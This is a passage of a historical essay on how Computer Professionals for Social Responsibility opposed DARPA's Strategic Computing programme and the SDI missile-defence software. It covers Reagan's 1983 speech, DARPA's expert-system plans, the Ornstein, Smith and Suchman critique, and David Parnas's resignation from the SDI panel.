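# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility against Strategic Computing and the software of "Star Wars"

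## The two weapons programmes and the group that opposed them

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American organisation of computer scientists that began as an electronic mailing list in 1981 and dissolved in 2013. In its early years it dealt only with how computers contributed to the risk of nuclear war, and it opposed two military programmes that the US government launched in 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", aimed to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Strategic Computing was a research programme to build machine intelligence and demonstrate it in military systems. CPSR's members held that computers were too unreliable for decisions on which so many lives depended. In June 1985 they gained an unexpected ally when David Parnas, a software engineer with no objection to defence work, resigned from the Pentagon's advisory panel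 on SDI computing because he thought nobody could ever trust the software.

### Reagan's speech

By the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than thirty years deterring each other. Each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. The Potomac Institute's *Sword of Heat*, a piece about SDI's chief scientist Gerold Yonas, puts the stockpiles before SDI at roughly 40,000 Soviet and 20,000 American weapons.

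A missile needed about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. That left just enough time for launch on warning, which means firing your own missiles when radars and satellites indicate an attack, before enemy warheads can destroy them on the ground. Under such a policy, a false signal or a software fault could start a nuclear war. Relations between the two countries had also got worse. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and Ronald Reagan won the presidency the next year on a promise to spend more on defence.

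Reagan gave a televised speech to the nation on 23 March 1983. About 80 percent of its 4,500 words dealt with rearmament, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), but he saved an unexpected proposal for the end. In that last part, the *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), he granted that the threat of retaliation had worked, then asked whether it would be better "to save lives than to avenge them". He called on the scientists who had created nuclear weapons to make them "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy missiles before they reached American or allied soil.

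Reagan actually ordered something more modest, a long-term research programme whose goal, he said, might not be reached before the end of the century. He described no design and did not mention computers in the passage on missile defence. He also did not say how effective the shield had to be. A defence that lets people stop worrying about nuclear attack has to stop nearly every missile, while one meant only to disrupt an attacker's plans can be useful even if many get through. The purpose of SDI was still unclear in Reagan's second term, according to Finn and DuPont's *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (2020), a history of CPSR's first decade. This ambiguity explains much of the later dispute over software, since people who disagreed about whether the program could work often had different shields in mind.

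*Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of the DARPA programme, reports that two Pentagon research managers, DARPA head Robert Cooper and his superior Richard DeLauer, doubted that missile defence would work and feared that it would take money from better projects. The White House sensed their reluctance and gave SDI its own office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), which opened in 1984 under James Abrahamson, an Air Force general who had run the space shuttle programme. Most of what SDIO managed was existing missile-defence research from around the government. Officials found that this research came to $1.6 billion and added $400 million so that the total would look worthy of the president's speech.

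### DARPA's plan, and why people mixed the two up

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon office that pays for long-range research. It had funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and much of American artificial intelligence research. On 28 October 1983 it published *Strategic Computing*, the plan for its new programme. The agency aimed to develop a "broad line of machine intelligence technology" and demonstrate it in a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help run a naval battle group. DARPA asked for $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and expected to spend about $600 million over five years. Reagan signed the first appropriation on 8 December 1983.

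Within eight months the same administration had announced two large military technology programmes that had "Strategic" in their names and relied heavily on computers. Many people thought they were a single programme. They did partly overlap. DARPA had housed some of the missile-defence research before SDIO took it over, and according to Roland, Cooper gave SDI its name. In its plan, DARPA had also used missile defence as an extreme example of a problem in which events would move so fast that people would have to leave almost everything to automatic systems. Readers could therefore reasonably think that Strategic Computing would provide the computing to run SDI's weapons.

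Some critics went further and suspected that the government was hiding part of the cost of Star Wars inside Strategic Computing. Roland's evidence does not fit this suspicion well. Cooper thought SDI's technologies would not succeed in his lifetime, and recalled that he got rid of as many as he could by having "dumped" them on the new office. He would be unlikely to do that if he were using Strategic Computing to hide SDI's costs. Finn and DuPont, drawing on an earlier study of SDI, do say that the government deliberately kept SDI's names and aims confused to promote it. But officials could have promoted SDI that way without using Strategic Computing as a cover.

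SDIO ran SDI, and everything in SDI served one mission, stopping ballistic missiles. DARPA ran Strategic Computing, whose products were for the Army, Navy and Air Force and, DARPA hoped, for civilian industry too. Finn and DuPont put SDI at $22 billion over eight years and Strategic Computing at $1 billion over ten. The $22 billion paid for research, while estimates at the time for building the whole shield ran from $400 billion to $800 billion.

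### What the computers would have to do

The computer scientists' argument over SDI was about battle management, the computing that tracks targets, separates warheads from decoys, assigns weapons and judges whether each shot succeeded. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favoured SDI, also includes the communication links between the hardware and its military commanders. The easiest way to see what this involves is to follow one attack from start to finish. The numbers below are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple.

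Suppose the Soviet Union fires 1,000 missiles at once, each carrying 10 warheads and 50 decoys. The best time to shoot is the boost phase, the first one to five minutes, when the rocket engines are burning. Infrared sensors on satellites can pick out the bright exhaust, and one hit destroys all of a missile's warheads and decoys. But the software has to establish that these really are missile launches, compute a track for each missile, choose which orbiting weapon fires at it, check whether it has been destroyed, and assign another weapon if it has not. If the engines burn for 200 seconds, the software has to handle five missiles a second, even if it spends no time confirming that the attack is real.

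If the defence does very well and destroys 900 of them, the remaining 100 still release their loads in what engineers call the post-boost phase, and the defence faces 1,000 warheads among 5,000 decoys. If the boost-phase weapons had failed completely, it would face 60,000 objects. In the midcourse phase, everything coasts through space for the next twenty minutes or so. The defence has plenty of time, but it has trouble telling warheads from decoys. Without air resistance, a light balloon travels on the same path as a heavy warhead, so the sensors have to find a subtler difference, perhaps in temperature or radar echo. The computers also have to track all 6,000 objects as they pass from one satellite's view to another's, without losing any or counting any twice. At the end of the decade the Pentagon was still paying for radar and laser imagers to sort threats from harmless objects, according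 to its *FY 1990/1991 Biennial RDT&E Descriptive Summary*, a budget document.

The terminal phase comes last, when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere. Air drags on the light decoys and burns them up, so the defence mostly no longer has to tell them from warheads, but the warheads are now a minute or less from their targets. If the midcourse weapons stopped 90 percent of the warheads, 100 are left, and ten of those get through if the terminal weapons also stop 90 percent.

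A defence that stopped all but ten of 10,000 warheads would still allow ten nuclear explosions. That figure also assumes that the layers fail independently. Each layer lets through 10 percent of what reaches it, and multiplying the three rates to get one in a thousand is valid only if whatever goes wrong in the boost phase does not also go wrong in midcourse. A fault in software that several layers share would break that assumption.

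### A mailing list at Xerox

CPSR is older than both programmes and grew out of a more general fear of nuclear war. The Public Sphere Project's dissolution notice, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, states that the group started in 1981 to question Strategic Computing, but this cannot be quite right, because DARPA did not publish its plan until two years later.

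Severo Ornstein was a hardware engineer who started out on SAGE, the Air Force's computerised air-defence system, and then helped to build the ARPANET. He left that job partly because the work was becoming increasingly military, and in 1976 he moved to the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a private laboratory in California. In an oral history held by the Computer History Museum (2016), he recalls that computer people did not discuss politics at work. After Reagan's election he was frightened enough to do it anyway, and sent a message around PARC's internal network saying that he was worried about nuclear war and asking what everyone else thought. Replies came almost at once. Some colleagues told him that he had no business raising such things at work, and others that the country had to be strong. Those who felt as he did started talking to each other.

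The discussion list dates from October 1981, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025), and people from Stanford soon joined it. The group met in Palo Alto in June 1982 and chose its name. It incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan's "Star Wars" speech set off a major controversy in computing.

Besides Ornstein, four people matter for the arguments that follow:

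- Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist with a strong philosophical bent, was CPSR's first president and wanted it to concentrate on the technical limits of computers.
- Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC who studied how people use machines, co-directed the Palo Alto chapter and often led the internal debates about what kind of objection to make.
- Terry Winograd, a Stanford professor who had made his name in artificial intelligence with an early program that could follow instructions in English, later served as president.
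- Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on the reliability of the computers in nuclear warning systems.

The general statement that Smith circulated in 1982 described weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". Ornstein had not been eager to found yet another organisation. He changed his mind because computing was so closely tied to the arms race, and because the public saw computer people as wizards of a sort and might listen to them.

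The computer scientists took from doctors the idea that a profession could take a moral position by speaking about what it knew. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which dated from the early 1960s, had about 4,000 members by April 1981. That month its president, the paediatrician Helen Caldicott, told an audience at the University of California, San Francisco that nuclear war was "a medical issue, not a political issue", according to a student newspaper report of 23 April reprinted in Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (2019). The computer scientists also copied the physicians' structure of local chapters. In an interview at the Computer History Museum, Ornstein later wondered whether that had been a mistake, because there are doctors everywhere, whereas computer researchers mostly lived around San Francisco Bay and Boston. Even so, CPSR had twenty-one chapters and 3,100 paying members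 at its peak in 1988-89, shortly before it turned towards civil liberties.

CPSR registered as a non-profit organisation. Its published guidelines said that its work was mainly educational and that it could not introduce or lobby for specific laws, so members could not campaign for a bill to cancel SDI. Instead, they explained to voters, reporters and other programmers why they thought the software would fail. They put out a newsletter, toured the country with a slide show, and placed an advertisement in the *San Jose Mercury News* warning that a computer failure or human error might start a nuclear war by accident. These limits suited Smith's preference for technical argument but were not the reason for it.

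### What it cost to object

DARPA was the largest single funder of computer science in the United States. Ornstein thought the National Science Foundation should have been funding the research. He explained DARPA's role by saying that the average senator had no idea what a computer was good for, but would listen if you said it could help "bomb them better". Computer scientists who spoke out against a DARPA programme were therefore criticising the most likely sponsor of their next grant, and probably of their colleagues' grants too.

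DARPA funded Strategic Computing with new money and left its existing computing budget alone, so nobody had to lose funding for others to gain it. The programme's eventual $1 billion was more than DARPA's computing office had spent in its first two decades. Roland finds that researchers generally welcomed the money, though many doubted the promises that came with it. At a conference in 1985, one participant called the programme "already a success" because "We've got the money." CPSR's opposition may have helped DARPA a little, since by Roland's account it made the programme more credible in the Pentagon.

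Open retaliation seems to have been rare. Finn and DuPont mention a large professional conference that refused CPSR a booth, and members who lost opportunities because military money was everywhere in the field. Members of another Silicon Valley activist group, who worked on defence contracts, risked their security clearances. PARC's managers did not support the activism, but they did not threaten anyone over it, and Xerox's money let researchers there do without DARPA's. Workers who tried to unionise the valley's chip plants in the same years, by contrast, were fired. The relative safety of PARC's researchers probably helps explain why the campaign started at a laboratory like theirs. An untenured professor living on DARPA grants had much more to lose, and nobody knows how many such people agreed with CPSR but kept quiet.

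In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman attacked Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the group's first big public statement on the programme. In 1985 CPSR hired an executive director, Gary Chapman, a former Special Forces medic. That June *The Atlantic* ran an article by Jon Jacky on SDI's software. Jacky believes it was the first in a popular magazine to explain that computing would be a serious problem for the shield (*Against artificial intelligence in weapons*). Parnas resigned the same month, and CPSR soon began circulating his papers.

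## DARPA's plan for intelligent weapons and CPSR's objection

Reagan had not described a design for his shield, so critics of SDI had to guess what its computers would do. DARPA gave its critics much more detail in its 1983 plan for Strategic Computing. The agency explained why it thought the armed forces needed intelligent machines, and its best evidence was a radar that had failed in a recent war. It also described what it would build first and how fast the computers would have to run.

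### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA described an unnamed war in which one side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to find aircraft and follow them through any manoeuvre, even if they dropped decoys. The other side had the same radar and found a way to beat it. Its aircraft approached in groups of four and broke away sharply in four different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group, jittered there, and lost all four.

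An example with invented numbers shows why this worked. Suppose four aircraft are 50 kilometres from a radar whose beam is one degree wide, so that it covers a circle about 870 metres across. One aircraft climbs, one dives, one goes left and one goes right, each moving away from the centre at 250 metres a second. The program tracks the average of their positions, which stays still because the four movements cancel out. All four aircraft leave the beam in less than two seconds, while the program continues to calculate the average correctly and track a point where there is no aircraft.

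The forces in the field recognised the problem, and DARPA thought the solution was logically simple, but the forces could not put it into the machine. Programmers at home had to recreate the attack and write and test new software, and then someone had to fly it out to the radar sites. Even as an emergency job, this took several days.

DARPA saw the same trouble across the whole military. Faster weapons with longer ranges had sped up battles, and the armed forces had added computers at every level to keep up. The United States also counted on smarter weapons to hold off larger armies. But battles were also becoming less predictable, and an ordinary program can only handle situations its programmers anticipated. When something new happened, commanders often had to rely on their people alone, who already had more information than they could handle. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed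 computers that could adapt.

This is a good argument, at least for conventional war. The enemy in the radar story defeated an expensive system for days by changing only a flight pattern.

### What expert systems were supposed to fix

DARPA placed much of its hope in expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists and were then the leading form of applied artificial intelligence. A rule for an aircraft mechanic might be that if hydraulic pressure falls while the pump is running normally, the system probably has a leak. Programmers keep the rules apart from the code that decides which rule to apply. DARPA valued this separation because the system could explain a conclusion by listing the rules that led to it, and people could change the rules quickly when circumstances changed. DARPA used the radar as an example again, because a crew might adapt such a system to a new tactic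 without waiting for programmers at home.

That remedy makes the repair faster, but the radar still loses the first four aircraft, because nobody writes the new rule until somebody has seen the old ones fail. Cutting the repair from days to hours would help a great deal in a long conventional war with raids every week, but in a nuclear attack there might be no second raid to prepare for. Much of the disagreement between DARPA and CPSR was over whether a system would get another chance after its first unexpected failure.

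DARPA also made a bolder claim for expert systems, one that CPSR attacked. DARPA wrote that the methods for mechanising practical knowledge, expert knowledge and common sense had "solidified" and were finding wide application. For example, it suggested that programmers could describe how a person finds the way through a city with a map and landmarks, then turn that description into a navigation program.

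### A truck, a cockpit and an aircraft carrier

DARPA picked one demonstration for each of the three services. The Army's was a self-driving vehicle. DARPA imagined it travelling up to 50 kilometres cross-country on reconnaissance, at speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. The vehicle would plan a route from a digital map, work out its position from landmarks, steer around unexpected obstacles, and identify targets when it arrived. DARPA also listed resupply, ammunition handling and "weapons delivery" as possible missions.

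The vehicle needed far more computing power than any available machine could provide. DARPA estimated that navigation would take about 6,500 rules, with the computer applying 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Vision would need between 10 billion and 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle therefore needed at least 250 times the computing power of those machines, and perhaps 3,000 times, from equipment that weighed no more than a few hundred pounds and used less than a kilowatt.

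For the Air Force, DARPA proposed a "pilot's associate". Combat pilots had dozens of switches, buttons and knobs on their control handles and more incoming data than they could follow. The associate would take over routine chores, watch for early signs of a malfunction, and talk with the pilot in ordinary speech over the noise of the cockpit. Each pilot would train his own, for example by telling it how sensitive to make the controls if the wing was damaged in combat. The associates would automatically share some of what they learned with one another. DARPA expected that just monitoring the basic flight systems, such as electrics and hydraulics, could take several thousand rules, run at perhaps 100 times the speed existing technology allowed.

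The Navy's battle management system, the most ambitious of the three, would help the commander of an aircraft carrier and its escorts decide what to do. It would first assemble a picture of the battle from all the available data and list what the enemy might intend, most likely first. It would then generate possible responses, run a very fast simulation of each, and explain which looked best. After the commander had chosen one, the system would write the operation plan, send it out, and check whether events were matching the simulation. At the end of each phase of the fighting, it would revise its own rules based on the results. DARPA estimated that the system would need some 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion for understanding English. DARPA and the Navy were already trying out expert systems on the carrier *Carl Vinson*.

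### Why DARPA chose problems it could not yet solve

DARPA wanted its projects to "pull" research along, so it chose ones that nobody could complete with existing technology. A driverless vehicle needs machine vision, which needs much faster processors, which need better chips. Setting a date for the vehicle would give vision researchers, computer designers and chip makers a common target. The vision software and processors would also have many other uses.

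DARPA also had a less technical reason for naming military applications. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, thought technological development was too uncertain for anyone to promise particular applications in advance. His boss, Robert Cooper, knew this but was willing to name them anyway, which is largely why he succeeded in selling the programme to Washington, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Finn and DuPont similarly find that DARPA's managers included the military applications to satisfy the generals and justify the programme to Congress. The military had long paid for AI research, but according to *Computing, research, and war*, it first tied that research to specific products in the 1980s.

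The budget for the first three years, in millions of dollars, gives some idea of how much of the programme was about weapons:

| Fiscal year | Military applications | Technology base | Infrastructure | Programme support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 6 | 26 | 16 | 2 | 50 |
| 1985 | 15 | 50 | 27 | 3 | 95 |
| 1986 | 27 | 83 | 36 | 4 | 150 |

The three military projects were due to get $48 million of the $295 million, or about 16 percent. More than half would go to the technology base, which covered chips, computer designs and general AI software. DARPA expected spending on applications to grow rapidly in the late 1980s and peak near the end of the programme, so the early budget made the programme look less military than DARPA meant it to become. Going by that budget, a computer scientist who wanted to support the programme could reasonably describe it as basic research with some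 military demonstrations attached.

### What Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published their objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 and another version in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1985. The ACM is the main professional society for American computer scientists, so the second version reached many of the people DARPA hoped to fund. *Computers and People*, a magazine that had long published concerns about nuclear weapons, reprinted it that spring.

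In this article they objected to one use of AI, automated decision-making in critical military situations. They had no complaint about military projects as such or about research on faster chips and computers, and they did not question "the power of AI as a new and important technology".

They then restated DARPA's reasoning in plain English. Faster battles push the armed forces to rely on computers. Current computers cannot handle the uncertainty, so the armed forces have to rely on people. People cannot cope with the complexity without computers, so the armed forces need better computers. DARPA assumed that somebody or something could make these decisions reliably if the technology improved enough. The three authors thought there might be no way to decide reliably in such circumstances, "with computers or with humans".

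Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wanted governments to stop creating situations in which anyone had to decide so fast, not simply to hand the same decisions back to people. Their argument is often remembered as a claim that humans decide better than machines. DARPA could easily have answered that claim by replying that a pilot with too much data to read also makes mistakes, and that a program that makes fewer is an improvement.

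They gave three reasons why such situations were becoming more common. Weapons were getting more powerful, so a mistake could do more damage. People were planning actions further ahead and from further away, so armed forces relied on long, complicated chains of command and communication. Everything was happening faster, which left less time to notice and stop a mistake. The danger came from the combination, since a powerful weapon is less worrying if its owner has a week to think. With all three, the United States and the Soviet Union had forces that could destroy both countries in less than an hour.

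They argued that a computer makes this worse because it responds well only to a limited range of situations. They pointed to the American missile-warning systems, which regularly gave false alarms that people had so far caught in time. An adaptive system of the kind DARPA wanted would need the common sense to recognise, as those people had, that something did not make sense, even without being warned about that particular fault.

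Finally, the three authors warned that people would overestimate the technology. AI researchers had a record of promising too much. In the 1950s many expected fully automatic translation soon, and it still did not exist. The three also accused the field of changing the meaning of its words. When researchers failed to give a machine "reasoning" or "understanding", they tended to use those words for whatever the machine could do. A general or senator who read that a program reasons would naturally assume that it reasons the way people do, and would trust it too much. So even a system that worked most of the time could make war more likely, because leaders who felt safe would get into more dangerous situations.

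This claim about false security is plausible, but it is about the psychology of policymakers, and it rested on little evidence beyond one Senate exchange in which Cooper suggested that technology might keep a president from making a mistake. DARPA had no better evidence for its opposite prediction that strong new defences would make a major conflict less likely.

### Giving directions to a friend

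The argument depends most on its claim about common sense. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman asked readers to imagine giving a friend directions to their house. You tell the friend which roads to take, but not what to do about a fallen tree, an accident or a flat tyre, because you can rely on the friend to manage. Almost anything the friend has learned in life might matter on the way, and neither of you can say beforehand what will. People mostly do not notice that they are using this background knowledge.

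DARPA's example of an expert system was one that finds its way through a city. DARPA thought a programmer could write down how a person does this. CPSR replied, in effect, that the programmer would write down the route-finding and leave out everything else the person uses to get there. An expert system can handle only what its rules cover. If a bridge has collapsed and no rule covers collapsed bridges, the system may continue towards the river without detecting a problem. CPSR concluded that, in AI systems as in all others, "unanticipated events are liable to trigger anomalous reactions", and added that existing expert systems had less common sense than a small child.

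Faster computers do not help with this. DARPA's vehicle would apply rules at least 70 times faster than existing systems, but it still could not apply a rule that nobody had written.

Two of CPSR's leading members were developing the same idea in books. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which grew out of her doctoral thesis, Suchman described pairs of people trying to use a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had given the system a plan for each kind of copying job. It inferred the users' progress from the few things it could detect, such as button presses, and then displayed the next instruction. It could not hear them discussing what the last instruction meant. If they misunderstood something but still pressed a button that fitted the plan, the system displayed the next instruction as usual, and the users took this to mean they had done the right thing.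 They might not realise they were in trouble until several steps later.

Suchman concluded that designers were wrong to treat a plan as a program that controls what a person does. She thought people use plans more loosely, to prepare. A canoeist about to go down some rapids may decide to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once the canoe is in the water she responds to the current from moment to moment, and the plan does not contain those responses. If Suchman is right, asking experts for their rules will never reveal everything they do, even if they answer honestly and at length.

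Terry Winograd approached the problem as an AI researcher. The program that made his name dealt only with a simulated table of toy blocks, a world small enough for him to specify completely. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, argued that this success did not carry over to the ordinary world. In one of their examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, and recognizing this requires knowing that the person is probably thirsty, which is not part of the definition of "water". Winograd and Flores thought that programmers always decide in advance which features of a situation count, and that their programs cannot take the rest into account.

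Both books came out after the 1984 article, so neither was its source, and the idea was older than all three. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on a background of skills and practices that nobody can turn into explicit rules. CPSR applied the idea to weapons, where a program's lack of common sense can kill people rather than just produce a bad translation.

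Ornstein, Smith and Suchman concluded more than their argument supports. They showed that nobody had written down common sense and that doing so would be very hard, but they wrote that these facts "undermine any attempts" to codify it. Others in the field disagreed, and in 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project whose staff planned to spend about ten years entering everyday knowledge by hand. The argument is also weaker against a machine that learns its background knowledge from experience, because nobody has to list that knowledge. DARPA did include machine learning among the abilities it wanted. But a naval system that revised its rules after each phase of a battle would need battles to learn from, so it could learn about nuclear battle only if one were fought.

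### Whether DARPA planned to automate strategic weapons

The *Bulletin* article limited its conclusion to decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence". Its argument therefore applies with full force only to systems that could set off a nuclear war or fail to stop one, and none of DARPA's three Strategic Computing projects was clearly such a system. A reconnaissance vehicle that drove into a river would not be a catastrophe. A bad suggestion from the pilot's associate could kill the pilot and destroy the aircraft, which would be terrible but not unusual in war. The naval system came closer, because both superpowers had nuclear weapons at sea and a wrong guess about what Soviet ships intended might start a fight between them.

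The authors dealt with this by claiming that DARPA's reliance on automatic systems was "meant to include the control of strategic weapons". As support, they quoted DARPA's description of defence against nuclear missiles as an "extremely stressing example" of a task that people would have to leave almost entirely to automatic systems. *Computers and People* reproduces DARPA's passage almost word for word, so the authors did not distort what they quoted.

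But they left out the first part of the paragraph, and the omission changes the meaning. In that part, DARPA was explaining why autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It wrote that present computers could not direct actions reliably in unpredictable situations, and that commanders worried about how such weapons would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules about when to fire might change quickly. DARPA mentioned missile defence as an extreme case of that worry, to show how hard the problem could get, and did not propose to build it. The "strategic weapons" here were the ones that would shoot missiles down. Some readers probably took the phrase to mean the nuclear missiles themselves, but DARPA did not suggest putting a computer in charge of launching those.

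On this evidence alone, CPSR claimed too much, but it did not use a stronger passage in DARPA's plan. At the end of its description of the naval system, DARPA wrote that much of the same hardware and software would also support other uses "with different data", including missile defence. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, soon made the link more explicit. Its *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) listed ballistic missile defence among the seven applications with the highest military payoff. The board's chairman noted that DARPA had already taken up three of the seven and was "actively considering" the rest. So DARPA had not made missile defence a goal of Strategic Computing, but it knew that the technology could serve that purpose and did not rule it out. CPSR would have been right to say so, and this would have weakened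 its argument very little.

CPSR's other quotations from DARPA have smaller problems. DARPA wrote that leaders would go on using computers for routine tasks but would "often" have to rely solely on their people in unpredictable situations. CPSR left out the routine tasks and the word "often", so DARPA seems to be describing a complete failure of existing computers. CPSR also wrote that the pilot's associate would need to be able to accept "high-level goal statements", a phrase DARPA used for driverless vehicles. The quotation about the naval system stops just before DARPA mentions the decision maker who would hear the system's explanations and select an option.

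None of these is serious alone, and a four-page article has to cut something. But the changes to the descriptions of the pilot's associate and the naval system make both look more independent of people than DARPA had described them. The changes were unnecessary, because DARPA had written openly that machines would carry out some complex tasks "even with complete autonomy", and had imagined driverless vehicles on "attack missions", a phrase the article quoted correctly.

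### How the programme's defenders answered

Cooper put DARPA's case to Congress in March 1984, before the CPSR article came out. According to a trade newspaper report that Newman (1984) copied to an online discussion group in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*, Cooper promised computers with up to 10,000 times the capability of existing hardware. These computers would understand speech and predict the consequences of military decisions, freeing commanders to think about the larger strategic issues. Pentagon officials told Congress that people and computers would be "collaborators" in controlling weapons. Cooper said the future balance of military power could depend on "superintelligent computers".

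The CPSR paper cites this report. Cooper's picture of the commander partly answers the paper's objection, since it keeps a person in charge of the most important decisions. But it doesn't address the problem of common sense. If the computer decides which information is important enough for the commander to see, and it fails to recognise something new, the commander may never hear about it.

Newman, who posted from a Xerox address, was more bothered by the phrase "wars by computer". He pointed out that Soviet computing was known to be backward, so the United States would be starting this round of the arms race alone. The group's moderator replied that earlier military research had also been aimed at military targets and had still been useful to civilian industry. He thought the only change was how boldly the military talked about its own importance. This was a fair answer to worries about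 the future of research, but CPSR's argument was about what would happen if weapons that worked as planned met a situation nobody had anticipated.

Jonathan Jacky, who had written the *Atlantic* article on SDI, covered the reaction in a chapter of *Computers in Battle*, a 1987 book that CPSR's director Gary Chapman edited with David Bellin. Jacky later called the responses from the programme's Defense Department advocates "blustering", and accused the computer scientists who defended it of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". He was a committed opponent, so his words are better evidence of the dispute's bitterness than of the quality of the replies.

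The most substantial defence from inside the profession was Mark Stefik's *Strategic Computing at DARPA*, a fifteen-page article published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985, five months after the CPSR article appeared there. Stefik built expert systems at Xerox PARC, where Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also worked. He judged the programme "ambitious, flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". According to Finn and DuPont, supporters like him saw a chance to change computer science research for generations. A researcher who valued the programme mainly for that reason could accept much of what CPSR wrote about weapons and still want the money spent, because better machine vision would be valuable even if the Army never got its vehicle. Roland concludes that the programme produced significant technology but did not achieve machine intelligence.

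The Pentagon's own advisers came closer to CPSR's argument than Stefik did. The members of the Defense Science Board task force, chaired by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, supported Strategic Computing and thought DARPA was "absolutely right" to organise it around three specific problems. But they compared a typical laboratory demonstration, which might have 100 rules and take a day to answer, with a system on which lives would depend, which might need 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second.

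They also warned that collecting those rules could cost more than the hardware and everything else combined, because it would require a full understanding of the human behaviour the system was meant to copy. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought nobody could get such an understanding by writing down rules, while the task force treated getting it as a large expense. Its members disagreed about how soon any of the applications would be ready, and some worried that the Pentagon might make bad purchasing decisions in the next decade as a result. They could not reconcile their views, so they published them side by side in signed appendices.

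## Parnas's argument that the SDI software could not be trusted

In May 1985 SDIO set up a panel of outside advisers, the Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, to identify the problems that computer scientists had to solve before anyone could deploy a missile defence. It invited David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, to join. By mid-July he had resigned and was telling newspapers that nobody would solve those problems.

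### The resignation

Parnas was hard to dismiss as an outsider because programmers knew him for the principle of "information hiding". Under this principle, the inner workings of each part of a program are hidden from the other parts, so that a programmer can change one part without breaking the others. Wordyard (2007), a blog by the journalist Scott Rosenberg, describes the idea as underlying modern object-oriented programming.

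Parnas had also worked on military computing. In the *Peace Magazine* interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he recalled that the Navy first hired him in 1971 to review a new computer design. He found it "incredibly inept" and spent several years helping the Naval Research Laboratory get it cancelled. In 1978 he began rewriting the navigation and weapon-delivery software for a fighter jet. He held a secret clearance and had never objected to defence work.

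SDIO paid its panel members $1,000 a day. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI", 1987), Parnas writes that the Pentagon told him SDI was a way out of the arms race and would end the fear of nuclear weapons. After attending the first meeting, he spent two weeks writing position papers on the problems the panel would face. On 28 June he sent his resignation, with 17 pages of memoranda, to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management. Parnas wrote that scientists had a duty to answer Reagan's appeal by saying that "we have no technological magic" that could do what he asked.

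The *New York Times* broke the story on 12 July. In *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, Mohr (1985) reported that the panel had nine scientists and quoted Offutt, who agreed it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. But Offutt said that SDI was a research programme and that he had asked Parnas and the others to find better techniques. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests.

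Two days later the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* described Parnas's resignation as the first known by a scientist hired by the SDI office. Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, told the newspaper he was not convinced that the software was either feasible or infeasible. Others thought Parnas had been too hasty in judging a system that nobody had designed yet.

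Parnas's main reasons for distrusting the software concerned the war it would have to fight, which would be the same for any design. That helps explain how he could rule out a decade of research in only two weeks.

*American Scientist* published the memoranda as eight short essays, and *Communications of the ACM* reprinted them that December. On 3 December Parnas testified before a Senate subcommittee on nuclear forces. His testimony appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986), which covers five days of testimony. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported that he warned of "catastrophic" failure and said his criticisms applied whether the software ran from one centre or from many separate computers. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories replied that the telephone network works well although its parts sometimes fail. Parnas answered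 that people use the network all the time and that no enemy is trying to make it fail.

Parnas had expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, and was surprised when he kept them.

### Why software is less reliable than other machines

The first essay in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) is about software in general. It starts from the observation that most products come with a warranty, while software often comes with a notice disclaiming one. Parnas thought that software was unreliable for mathematical reasons and that even the best programmers in the world had this trouble, though the public tended to blame incompetent ones.

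Traditional engineering mostly deals with continuous systems, in which a small change in input produces a small change in output. Wordyard gives the example of the volume knob on an old radio. If 2 is soft and 10 is loud, you know without trying it that 7 is somewhere in between. An engineer can therefore test a few points and calculate the rest. This is true only within limits, since a steel column under a growing load will hold for a long time and then suddenly buckle. Parnas allowed for that by requiring components to stay within their normal operating range, which engineers check with tests.

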